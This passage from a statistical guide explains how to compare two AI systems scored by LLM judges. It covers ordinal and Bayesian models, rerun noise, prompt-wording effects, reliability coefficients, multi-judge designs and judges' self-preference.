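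B's ten scores are one 3, seven 4s and two 5s. Suppose B's quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A tenth of that distribution lies below −1.28, which is a first estimate of the cutpoint between 3 and 4. Eight tenths lie below 0.84, which is a first estimate of the cutpoint between 4 and 5. The two lower cutpoints can't be estimated this way because B received no 1s or 2s.

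The next step is to move the curve for A while keeping the cutpoints fixed. A received 5s on 40% of the items. For 40% of its curve to lie above 0.84, the centre must be at about 0.59. The shifted curve also predicts 57% 4s and 3% 3s, close to the observed 60% and none. In symbols, the model is:

probability of a score of *k* or lower = Φ(*τ_k* − *β*)

Here *τ_k* is the cutpoint above score *k*, *β* is the shift (zero for B), and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value.

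Software estimates the cutpoints and the shift together, choosing the values that make all twenty scores most probable. For the running example, the cutpoints are −1.40 and 0.92, and the shift is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.56. The p-value is about 0.20, almost the same as for the t test. In the fitted model, A has a 42% chance of scoring 5 on an item and B has an 18% chance. This apparently large difference comes from only four 5s for A and two for B.

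This simple version ignores the pairing. A mixed model accounts for the pairing by adding a term for each item's difficulty, which raises or lowers both systems' curves together. The model also assumes that A and B vary equally around their averages and that the shift is the same at every cutpoint. Extensions can relax both assumptions, but they add quantities to estimate, and twenty scores that are nearly all 4s and 5s provide little information about them.

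### The probability that A is better

A tester needs Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that A is better, because a p-value does not give it. Bayesian statistics combines the data with a prior to produce a result called the posterior. The prior describes how plausible each possible true gap was before the scores came in.

The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every true gap as equally plausible. If the differences are roughly normal and the prior for their spread is also uninformative, the posterior for the true gap is a t distribution centred on 0.3, with a width set by the standard error of 0.213. The probability that A is better is the share of this distribution above zero, about 90%, which equals one minus half the t-test p-value (1 − 0.19/2).

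A 90% probability and a p-value of 0.19 describe the same evidence. For a developer who must pick a system today and can switch freely, 90% is a good reason to pick A. It is much weaker support for a published claim, because one in ten such claims would name the wrong system even if the flat prior were right.

The flat prior is also unrealistic. It makes a gap of 3 points as plausible as a gap of 0.1, although the two systems may differ only in a sentence of instructions. A tester who expects the systems to be close can use a normal prior centred on zero. Its standard deviation states how close: with 0.2, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true gap is less than 0.2 in either direction. The effect on the running example is:

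| Prior for the true gap | Probability that A is better | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 90% | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 88% | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 81% | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 71% | 0.05 |

The estimated gap falls faster than the probability that A is better. A tester who expected a difference of about 0.1 points should still lean towards A, but no longer believe that the lead is near 0.3. The choice of prior would matter less with more items.

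Because the prior has so much influence here, a report should state and justify it, as *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) recommends for language research. Earlier comparisons of similar systems are a good basis for choosing the prior. If a team has tested twenty revisions of a prompt and most changed the average score by less than 0.2, the third row of the table is more appropriate than the first.

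Priors that look neutral can also have a large effect. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes treating each score as a category and using a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior for the probabilities of several categories. This works for any rubric and needs no simulation. But a uniform Dirichlet prior has the same effect as adding one extra 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to each system's ten scores. The added scores would make up a third of the total, lowering A's average from 4.4 to 3.93 and B's from 4.1 to 3.73. The gap would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2, and the probability that A is better would be only about 70%.

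*Don't Pass@k* also advises testers to declare a difference only if the two systems' intervals do not overlap. That rule is stricter than necessary for paired scores because it ignores any correlation between the two systems' scores on the same items. An interval for the difference between the systems is more informative.

Arawjo's Bayesian interval for paired rubric scores uses a much weaker prior, which counts as much as a single item. If the differences are rescaled so that a tie falls at the prior's centre, the interval for the running example is −0.16 to 0.70, slightly narrower than the t interval. The probability that A is better is again about 90%.

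### Models for judge scores

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have combined the ordinal and Bayesian approaches in models for AI evaluations. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use an ordered-logistic model, a close relative of ordered probit with a slightly different curve. In their main example, two systems answer 50 questions, and a human and a model judge both score every answer from 1 to 10. The underlying quality of an answer is:

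quality = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × grader + *β*₂ × system

The grader term is +1 for the model judge and −1 for the human, and the system term is +1 for A and −1 for B. The difference between the systems is 2*β*₂, where *β*₂ is the system term's coefficient. The same fit shows whether the model judge is harsher than the human, and another term can capture a judge's preference for one system. The examples all use simulated data, so they show how to fit the model but not how well it works on real judge scores.

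A tester with ten paired items would need to adapt it. The equation above has no term for the item, so it ignores the pairing, although a later version in the paper includes one. The published priors for the cutpoints were also designed for ten score levels. On a five-point scale, they would imply that an average system scores 5 on nearly 80% of items, whereas only 30% of the running scores are 5s. The prior for the difference between systems is wide, so it wouldn't assume that A and B are close.

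Dubois and colleagues also suggest setting a range of differences too small to matter. In the running example, a tester might decide that a true gap below 0.1 is not worth acting on. With the flat prior, the probability that A leads by more than 0.1 is 81%, compared with 90% for a lead of any size.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader family of hierarchical models, which are useful when the data fall into groups, such as several questions on each of several topics. The model estimates a result for each group but pulls it towards the overall average, most strongly when the group has few observations. This partial pooling keeps a topic with three questions from producing an extreme estimate.

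Luettgau and colleagues recommend such models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and cite a rule of thumb that t tests need 20 to 30 data points per group. However, a t test is valid with ten differences, or even three, if they follow a normal curve. Partial pooling also adds little to a single comparison of two systems on ten unrelated items, because there are no groups to pool. It would be more useful if the ten items came from five documents, or if the tester were comparing eight versions of a prompt on the same items.

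*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* provides some evidence that hierarchical Bayesian models help with grouped data. It compared them with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On a benchmark of AI agents, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates.

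NIST found that when generalized linear mixed models, a related class, fit the data well, they give accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently. They also rest on more assumptions. A tester can check some of these with a large benchmark, but ten score pairs are too few for a meaningful check.

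## Measuring how much the judge's own scores vary

The same judge might have given some of the twenty outputs different scores on another run. This rerun noise is part of the variance of 0.456 among the paired differences, but the tester can't tell from the scores in the table how large a part. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how small a gap judge-scored benchmarks can detect, Anand (2026) notes that a single run cannot separate rerun noise from a judge's stable reactions to particular outputs. To measure the noise, the tester has to have the judge score the same outputs again.

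### Scoring the same outputs again

The tester keeps the twenty outputs fixed and sends each one to the judge several times, with the same prompt and settings and in a fresh conversation each time. For each output, the tester computes the variance of the repeated scores. The average of these variances is the rerun variance, and its square root is the rerun standard deviation.

Suppose the judge scores each of 20 outputs five times. Four outputs get the same score on every run, so their variance is zero. Each of the other sixteen gets one score that is a point away from the other four, such as 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. These five scores average 4.8, their squared distances from the average add up to 0.8, and their variance is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. The rerun variance is then 16 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.16, and the rerun standard deviation is 0.4.

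This takes 100 calls to the judge but no new outputs from A or B. If the systems produced new outputs for each run, the variation in scores would reflect the systems' randomness as well as the judge's.

### How much scores changed in published tests

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used this procedure on 29 tasks from ten categories, including writing, coding, reasoning and ethics. Each task had two good responses of similar quality, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small and now dated OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, at a temperature of 1.

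*The Coin Flip Judge?* found that when a judge scored the same response repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. This rerun noise accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the scores, and differences between tasks accounted for the rest. Averaged over 50 runs, the scores of the two responses to a task typically differed by only 0.19 points under GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 under GPT-4.1-mini, in either direction. The overall difference between the two sets of responses was not significant under either judge (p = 0.83 and 0.13, respectively).

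The paper compares these small gaps with the 95% margin of error for a single score, which is ±1.2 points. That margin is a good reason not to rank two responses on one score each, but averages over many tasks are less noisy. If a judge scored each response to the 29 tasks once, rerun noise would give the gap between the two averages a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(2/29), or about 0.16, and a 95% margin of error of about ±0.3.

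The two judges also compared each pair of responses directly, again 50 times, and answered A, B or tie. The paper's measure of stability is the flip rate, the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict. The flip rate averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of tasks accounted for most of the flips. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning task; a rate above 50% is possible because there are three verdicts. Flips were rare on knowledge and role-play tasks and common on coding tasks. A single run matched the most common verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 runs matched it about 95% of the time.

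These flip rates probably overstate rerun noise, because the study also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, which may have changed some verdicts. GPT-4o-mini also preferred response A on 21 of the 29 tasks. The paper interprets this as a bias towards the response shown first, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favoured response A because it had written it.

Flips are also more likely between these closely matched responses than in a comparison with an obvious winner. But the responses averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for scores to rise, so the rerun standard deviation could be larger for weaker responses. The two judges preferred the same response on only 22 of the 29 tasks, even though both came from one provider.

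*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open-weight judges three times each at a temperature of 0.6. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the judges labelled summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a source text, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. Qwen3 was less consistent when choosing the better of two conversations, giving the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

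In a third test, the judges scored news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Across reruns, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were quite consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were very inconsistent on fluency. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge will be as consistent on one rubric as on another.

*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, reports less noise. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 200 outputs ten times on each of several measures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the repeated scores of an output had an average standard deviation between 0.043 and 0.054. On a scale from 1 to 5, that would be about 0.2, and the 0.6 points in *The Coin Flip Judge?* would be about 0.27. These conversions are rough, since a judge that can only give whole scores can't change a score by a fraction of a point. They suggest that 0.4 is plausible for a noisy judge but higher than many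 testers will find.

### Temperature zero and stored replies

Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduces rerun noise but doesn't eliminate it, even though the model should then always choose its most likely reply. The *MÖVE* judge ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and its scores still varied. OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical replies under these settings.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, with one task still at 50%. The test ran ten pairwise comparisons per task and did not use scores. The paper suggests that the remaining flips occur because the provider's computers process requests in batches and may round numbers slightly differently each time. These small differences can change the reply when two replies are almost equally likely.

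A judge that gives the same score every time can still be wrong. Suppose a judge that replies with only a number has a 60% chance of giving an output a 5 and a 40% chance of giving it a 4, so its average over many runs would be 4.6. At temperature zero it always gives a 5, which is 0.4 too high, and rerunning it would neither reveal nor reduce the error. A trivial edit to the prompt might change the score to 4. These errors differ from item to item, so they still add to the variance of the paired differences, and the usual standard error accounts for them.

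Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the judges' labels for the summaries with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones:

| Judge | Single run, on average | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
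| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier have only weak evidence for their conclusion that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the usual variation between single runs. The gains from a majority vote, between 1.2 and 2.5 points, are more convincing. Averaging several runs at a normal temperature is therefore a better way to handle variation in the judge's scores than turning off sampling.

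A judge can also appear perfectly consistent because it never scored the output a second time. Anand sent requests to the model provider through a gateway, which stored each reply and returned it when the same request came in again. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, so the rerun variance appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the problem by logging the identifier attached to each reply.

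A tester should turn off response caching and check that each repeated call returns a new identifier. Prompt caching, which some providers offer to cut costs, reuses only the processing of the input, so the model still generates a new reply.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

To measure how much the result depends on the wording of the judge's prompt, the tester writes several versions that state the same criteria, scores all twenty outputs with each version and computes the gap between the two systems' scores each time. Reruns with one prompt don't measure this, because the wording stays the same.

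A new wording can change the gap by raising some paired differences and lowering others, which is the kind of variation the standard error already reflects. It can also change the gap by favouring one system across all items, and the standard error from a single wording does not include this effect.

Some variation between wordings is rerun noise. If the rerun standard deviation is 0.4 and each wording is run once, the difference between two systems' scores on an item has a rerun variance of 0.32. Noise alone then gives the gap between their average scores over ten items a standard deviation of √(0.32 / 10), or 0.18. A gap of 0.2 under one wording and 0.4 under another is therefore no evidence that the wording matters. Running each wording five times would reduce this standard deviation to 0.08.

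This problem affects the wording test in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which used pairwise verdicts. Two prompts with the same criteria led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases (ten tasks, each with two judges). But each majority came from only 20 runs, so on a close task it could have changed by chance. The second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

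Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made much smaller changes to the prompt: typing errors in a few words, three added line breaks, or synonyms for five verbs and adjectives. Seven judges scored texts and images with the original prompt and each altered version, all at temperature zero.

Choi and colleagues use a statistical model closely related to the ordered-logistic model to estimate each output's underlying quality. For each wording, they then measure how much quality varies among outputs that received the same score. If this figure changes by no more than about 10% between wordings, they call the judge consistent.

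No judge handled typing errors consistently on every criterion. For news summaries, GPT-4o's figure varied by 5% or 6% on three criteria but by 29% on coherence. GPT-4o-mini's varied by only 4% on relevance and 6% on coherence, but by 60% on fluency and 92% on factual consistency.

More detailed instructions generally reduced the variation. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, the variation fell from 28% to 10% with a detailed prompt and to 1% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But adding the reasoning instruction made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five dialogue criteria. These percentages can't go into a standard error because they are not in rating points, so a tester still needs to compute the gap under each wording.

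Two or three wordings of the judge's prompt are too few to measure precisely how much the wording changes its scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated studies in which a judge scored 210 responses with three versions of its prompt. In one scenario, the true variance between wordings was about 0.18. The studies' estimates of it were right on average, but their standard deviation was also 0.18, so a single study could easily have been far off.

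### Why a reliability coefficient can mislead

Many papers summarise a judge's consistency in a reliability coefficient, a number that usually lies between 0 and 1. For repeated scores, the basic form is:

reliability = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + rerun variance)

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports coefficients of this kind, 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These coefficients depend on the outputs being scored as much as on the judge. In the running example, A's ten scores have a variance of 0.267. If 0.16 of that is rerun noise, the variance between the outputs is 0.107 and the reliability is 0.107 / 0.267, or 0.40. If the same judge, with the same rerun noise, scored a mix of good and bad outputs whose true scores had a variance of 1, the reliability would be 1 / 1.16, or 0.86.

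Zhu showed the same effect for KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the elements of a checklist rank the responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-element checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdicts were known, and 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it couldn't be used to tell this judge from a perfect one.

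In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the responses varied in quality. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate got almost the same coefficient when the second scored a more varied set of responses.

Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects to this rule because a low value can also mean that the outputs were similar. This may partly explain the poor fluency results in *Rating Roulette*, since Krippendorff's alpha also falls when most outputs deserve about the same score.

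High coefficients can also mislead. In a small pilot by Zhu, the judge gave each of 20 responses the same score on both runs, so the coefficient was 1.000, but it would have been 1.000 even if those scores were wrong. For comparing A and B, the standard deviation across reruns, in rating points, is more useful than any of these coefficients because it shows directly how much of the uncertainty in the gap comes from the judge.

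### Rerun noise is already in the standard error

The standard error of 0.213 already includes the rerun noise, so adding a separate measurement of that noise would count it twice. With a rerun standard deviation of 0.4, the rerun variance of the gap is 0.32 / 10 = 0.032. Adding this to the squared standard error would wrongly raise the standard error from 0.213 to 0.278.

Anand's data offer some support for this. Anand collected additional, independently generated sets of outputs for twelve systems, so that each system could be compared with itself, where the true gap is zero. The most common evaluation protocol found a significant difference in 2.5% of these comparisons, fewer than the intended 5%. If the usual calculation left out an important source of random noise, the false positive rate should have been above 5%.

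The rerun noise is still useful to know because it shows how much the tester could gain from more runs. Each score has a rerun variance of 0.16, so the difference between two scores has a rerun variance of 0.32, which is 70% of the observed variance of 0.456. The other 0.136 comes from the choice of items, the randomness of the systems' outputs and the judge's stable reactions to particular outputs.

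If the judge scores every output five times and the tester averages the scores, the rerun part falls to 0.32 / 5 = 0.064. The variance of the differences becomes 0.136 + 0.064 = 0.200, and the standard error is √(0.200 / 10) = 0.141. If the gap stayed at 0.3, *t* would be 2.12, still below the required 2.262. The p-value would be 0.06, and the 95% interval would run from −0.02 to 0.62.

The benefit is much smaller if the judge is less noisy to begin with:

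| Rerun standard deviation | Share of the difference variance | Standard error with five runs | *t* if the gap stays at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.198 | 1.52 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.177 | 1.70 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.141 | 2.12 |

Rerunning even a noisy judge has a limited effect. In Anand's formula for the error of a system's average, more runs reduce only the rerun variance, which is divided by the number of runs.

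The gap is also unlikely to stay at 0.3, because that figure comes from a single run and rerun noise alone gives it a standard deviation of 0.18. If the tester adds four runs to the original one, the average gap will typically move up or down by about 0.16. A gap of 0.46 would raise *t* to about 3.3 and strengthen the case for A, while a gap of 0.14 would lower *t* to about 1 and remove most of that case.

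A tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the gap becomes significant would produce extra false positives. If the tester reruns only the comparisons that looked promising, their gaps will tend to shrink, because luck probably helped make them look promising.

### Five runs of ten items are not fifty items

Scoring ten items five times gives fifty paired differences, but these come from only ten items and twenty outputs. They are therefore not independent, and a t test on all fifty would wrongly treat them as if they were.

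A gateway that returns stored replies produces the same data set as pasting the ten original pairs into a spreadsheet five times. The gap is still 0.3, but the standard error falls from 0.213 to 0.091 and the p-value from 0.19 to 0.002, even though the copies add no information.

Scores from real reruns vary, but counting them as separate observations causes an error similar to counting exact copies. With a rerun standard deviation of 0.4 and a gap of 0.3, treating the differences as fifty separate observations would give a standard error of about 0.094 and a p-value of about 0.003. The tester gets the correct values, 0.141 and 0.06, by averaging each system's five scores on each item, as with several outputs per item, and then testing the ten resulting differences.

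This mistake gets worse with more runs. With 100 runs, the tester would have 1,000 differences and an apparent standard error of 0.021. The real standard error could not fall below 0.116, because the comparison would still use the same ten items and one output per item from each system.

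## Checking whether another judge would agree

Rerunning the judge reduces the noise in its scores but can't show whether another model would agree. A different judge might give A a smaller lead or put B ahead. To find out, the tester has to give the same twenty outputs to at least one other judge.

### Harshness cancels, but preference does not

On the mental-health test MindEval, Zhu and colleagues had five models score each other's conversations and their own from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores of three of the systems under each judge:

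| System | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.86 | 4.67 | 4.05 | 4.72 | 4.84 |
| GPT | 4.04 | 4.51 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.39 |
| Gemini | 3.90 | 4.49 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.31 |
| GPT − Gemini | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Claude − GPT | −0.18 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 1.45 |

The Claude judge scored GPT more than a point lower than the Llama judge did, and Gemini lower by about the same amount, so the gap between the two systems hardly changed. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.14 under all five judges.

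The gap between Claude and GPT depends heavily on the judge. Combining the published margins of error for the separate averages gives a 95% interval for the gap of −0.30 to −0.06 under the Qwen judge and 1.29 to 1.61 under the Claude judge. Each interval excludes zero, so a tester with only one of these judges could have reported a significant result, but the winner would have depended on which judge they used.

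Part of the difference is self-preference. The Claude judge scored Claude 0.41 points above the five-judge average and scored the other four systems below average. Claude's average lead over GPT drops from 0.50 points with all five judges to 0.25 without the Claude and GPT judges.

An interval from one judge's scores can't reveal such a preference, because a preference changes the average difference without changing the spread. If the judge in the running example favours A by 0.3 points on every item, removing the preference would reduce the gap to zero but leave the standard error at 0.213. The interval of −0.18 to 0.78 therefore estimates the gap this judge would find with unlimited items, and other judges may find a different one.

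Anand's comparisons of systems with themselves couldn't reveal a preference either, because it would apply to both sets of outputs and cancel.

### A crossed model of judge scores

A study needs a crossed design, in which every judge scores every system on every item, to separate harshness from preference. Anand used this design with nine judges and 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Each judge scored each output three times from 0 to 5, using the same general rubric throughout. The items came from three public benchmarks of open-ended prompts (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand had screened for items that separate systems well. The group of systems was slightly different for the fourth set.

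Anand's model treats each score as an overall average plus eight deviations:

score = average + system + item + judge + system × item + system × judge + item × judge + system × item × judge + residual

Here × marks an interaction, meaning an effect that belongs to a particular combination. When the same judges score two systems on the same items, some of the terms cancel:

| Term | What it represents | Effect on the gap |
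|---|---|---|
| System | How well the system does overall | This is what the tester wants to know |
| Item | How hard the item is | Cancels |
| Judge | How harsh the judge is | Cancels |
| Item × judge | A judge's extra harshness on one item | Cancels |
| System × item | A system's strength on one item, including luck in its output | Shrinks with more items |
| System × judge | A judge's preference for one system across all items | Shrinks only with more judges |
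| System × item × judge | A judge's stable reaction to one output | Shrinks with more items or judges |
| Residual | Rerun noise | Shrinks with more items, judges or runs |

Each term has its own variance, written σ² with the initials of the term. The four terms that don't cancel make up the error variance of one system's average:

error variance = σ²_si / *n_i* + σ²_sj / *n_j* + σ²_sij / (*n_i* × *n_j*) + σ²_e / (*n_i* × *n_j* × *n_r*)

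Here *n_i* is the number of items, *n_j* the number of judges and *n_r* the number of runs per judge, while σ²_e is the residual variance. The minimum detectable difference (MDD), the smallest observed gap that would be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, is:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The formula doubles the error variance because both systems' scores add error to the gap between them. It has no term for how much systems differ in general, so it avoids the main weakness of reliability coefficients.

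### The limit with one judge

With a single judge, *n_j* is 1. As the number of items grows, every term with *n_i* in its denominator approaches zero, and only the system-by-judge variance remains:

lowest possible MDD with one judge = 1.96 × √(2 × σ²_sj)

Adding items or runs of the same judge can't reduce this value. On Anand's four item sets, it ranged from 0.40 to 1.09 points on the 0-to-5 scale. With 30 items, one judge and one run, the MDD ranged from 0.58 to 1.24. On a 1-to-5 scale, which has four steps instead of five, the MDD would range from about 0.46 to 0.99.

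These figures depend on which judges belong to the panel. Three of Anand's nine were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind that many published papers used, and a second copy of one judge, reached through a different provider. Anand considers the other six, all current models, a better guide to what a tester would use today. For these six, the study reports a reliability limit instead of an MDD:

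reliability limit with one judge = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

This is the highest reliability that one judge can reach with unlimited items, and σ²_s is the variance between systems. By convention, 0.8 is good enough. The last two columns show how many judges are needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items and three runs:

| Item set | MDD, 30 items, nine-judge panel | Limit, nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed, nine-judge panel | Judges needed, six current judges |
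|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened items | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

Current judges disagree less about which systems are better, so a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets. Better judges don't remove the limit, because it follows from the formula whenever σ²_sj is above zero. This limit applies to pointwise scoring with this rubric, and Anand found a much higher one with pairwise judging.

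A judge with a reliability of 0.9 across 42 very different systems may still be unable to separate two similar ones. Anand estimated that neighbouring systems in the true top ten were only 0.010 to 0.013 points apart on average. One judge would put two such neighbours in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance, and three judges would do little better.

The usual error bars don't account for the choice of judge. Anand's intervals, computed by resampling only the items, extended 0.34 to 0.49 points to each side of the gap. The single-judge MDDs were 1.3 to 2.8 times as large because they also allow for the choice of judge.

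### The minimum detectable difference with ten items

The formula can also be applied to ten items. For MT-Bench, Anand reports a system-by-item variance of 0.286 and a system-by-item-by-judge variance of 0.267. The other two variances have to be inferred. The variance between systems is 0.044, so the limit of 0.600 implies a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029. The MDD of 0.63 at 30 items then implies a residual variance of about 0.12. The results below are derived from the two reported and two inferred variances and do not appear in Anand's paper.

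With one judge and one run, the error variance is 0.0286 + 0.029 + 0.0267 + 0.012, or about 0.096. The MDD is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.096) = 0.86 on the 0-to-5 scale. More judges reduce it as follows:

| Judges scoring the ten items | MDD, 0-to-5 scale | MDD, 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.38 |

A gap of 0.3 is less than half the minimum detectable difference with one judge and ten items. Detecting it under these conditions takes both more items and more judges, because the minimum detectable difference is still 0.38 with ten items and unlimited judges, or with one judge and unlimited items.

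The true MDDs for ten items are probably somewhat larger, because Anand recommends replacing 1.96 with a t multiplier when there are very few items. With a multiplier of 2.262, the one-judge MDD on the 1-to-5 scale would be about 0.79. Current judges would lower the MDD. With 1.96, it would be 0.62 instead of 0.69 if their limit of 0.798 came entirely from a smaller system-by-judge variance.

The running example is less noisy than MT-Bench. Based on its standard error alone, the smallest significant gap would be 2.262 × 0.213 = 0.48, but this leaves out the judge's relative preference between the two systems. A system-by-judge variance of 0.029 gives that preference a standard deviation of 0.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale, or 0.19 on the 1-to-5 scale. Including it raises the standard error from 0.213 to √(0.213² + 0.19²), or about 0.29. Even with the smaller multiplier of 1.96, the interval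 would then run from −0.26 to 0.86.

The interval should include this variance if the tester claims that A would also score higher under other judges of this kind. If the claim is only about the gap under the judge the tester used, the original standard error is correct.

### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, takes a similar approach called "total evaluation error". Survey researchers have long treated every stage of a survey as a possible source of error, and Messing does the same for items, prompt wordings, temperatures, models and repeated runs. The method varies all of these together in a small pilot study, then uses a statistical model to estimate how much error each contributes and predict how precise other designs would be.

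In one application, three judges rated 141 responses from four systems on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score. Judges' disagreements about particular items added 16.7%, and differences in how prompt wording affected each judge's scores added 12.4%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones.

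These percentages can't be applied directly to a gap between two systems. Much of the 43.8% may come from differences in how harsh the judges are, since a judge that calls more responses unsafe lowers every system's score. Harshness matters when a developer has to show that one system is at least 95% safe, but it cancels out of the gap when the same judge scores both systems. Messing also lists as a limitation that the model doesn't include a system-by-judge interaction.

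Messing's second test is closer to a comparison of systems. It used 4,676 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Three judges assessed every battle under five prompt wordings. Messing then simulated a tester who used only one judge and one wording, and checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings. It did so reasonably often with 100 battles, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The larger sample narrowed the interval but left it centred on the result for one judge and one wording.

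### Asking a second judge

The simplest check is to have a second judge score the same outputs and compute its own gap. Suppose another judge scores the twenty outputs in the running example and gives these invented differences:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B, first judge | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
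| A − B, second judge | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| First minus second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |

A's lead disappears under the second judge. The third row tests whether the first judge favours A. Its ten numbers average 0.3 with a standard error of 0.153, so the 95% interval for the disagreement runs from −0.05 to 0.65. Because this interval includes zero, the two judges may simply have scored three outputs differently, without the first favouring A in general.

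Ten items are usually too few to tell whether another judge would agree. With the MT-Bench variances, the difference between two judges' gaps would have a standard deviation of 0.31 points on the 1-to-5 scale even if neither judge had an overall preference. With preferences of the usual size, it would be 0.42.

The last row gives the best estimate from both judges, a gap of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.198 and an interval from −0.30 to 0.60. This interval is for the average of these two judges, and a claim about other judges would need a wider one.

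A judge should also not come from the same model family as either system. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour responses from their own family, such as a Qwen judge favouring a different Qwen model. Models from four families judged each other's responses to 194 prompts in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.

Awuni and colleagues measured judges' preference for their own model family by comparing different judges' support for the same family, such as whether Qwen's responses got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. The preference was 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, and between 3.4 and 8.4 points across the four families. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families confuses preference with quality, because a judge from a strong family should support that family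 more often. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen by 16.0 points and the Yi judge didn't favour Yi at all.

Choosing a judge unrelated to the systems being compared removes only part of the problem. In Anand's data, self-preference explained between 0.8% and 4.8% of the system-by-judge variance, so most of the judges' preferences for particular systems had other causes.

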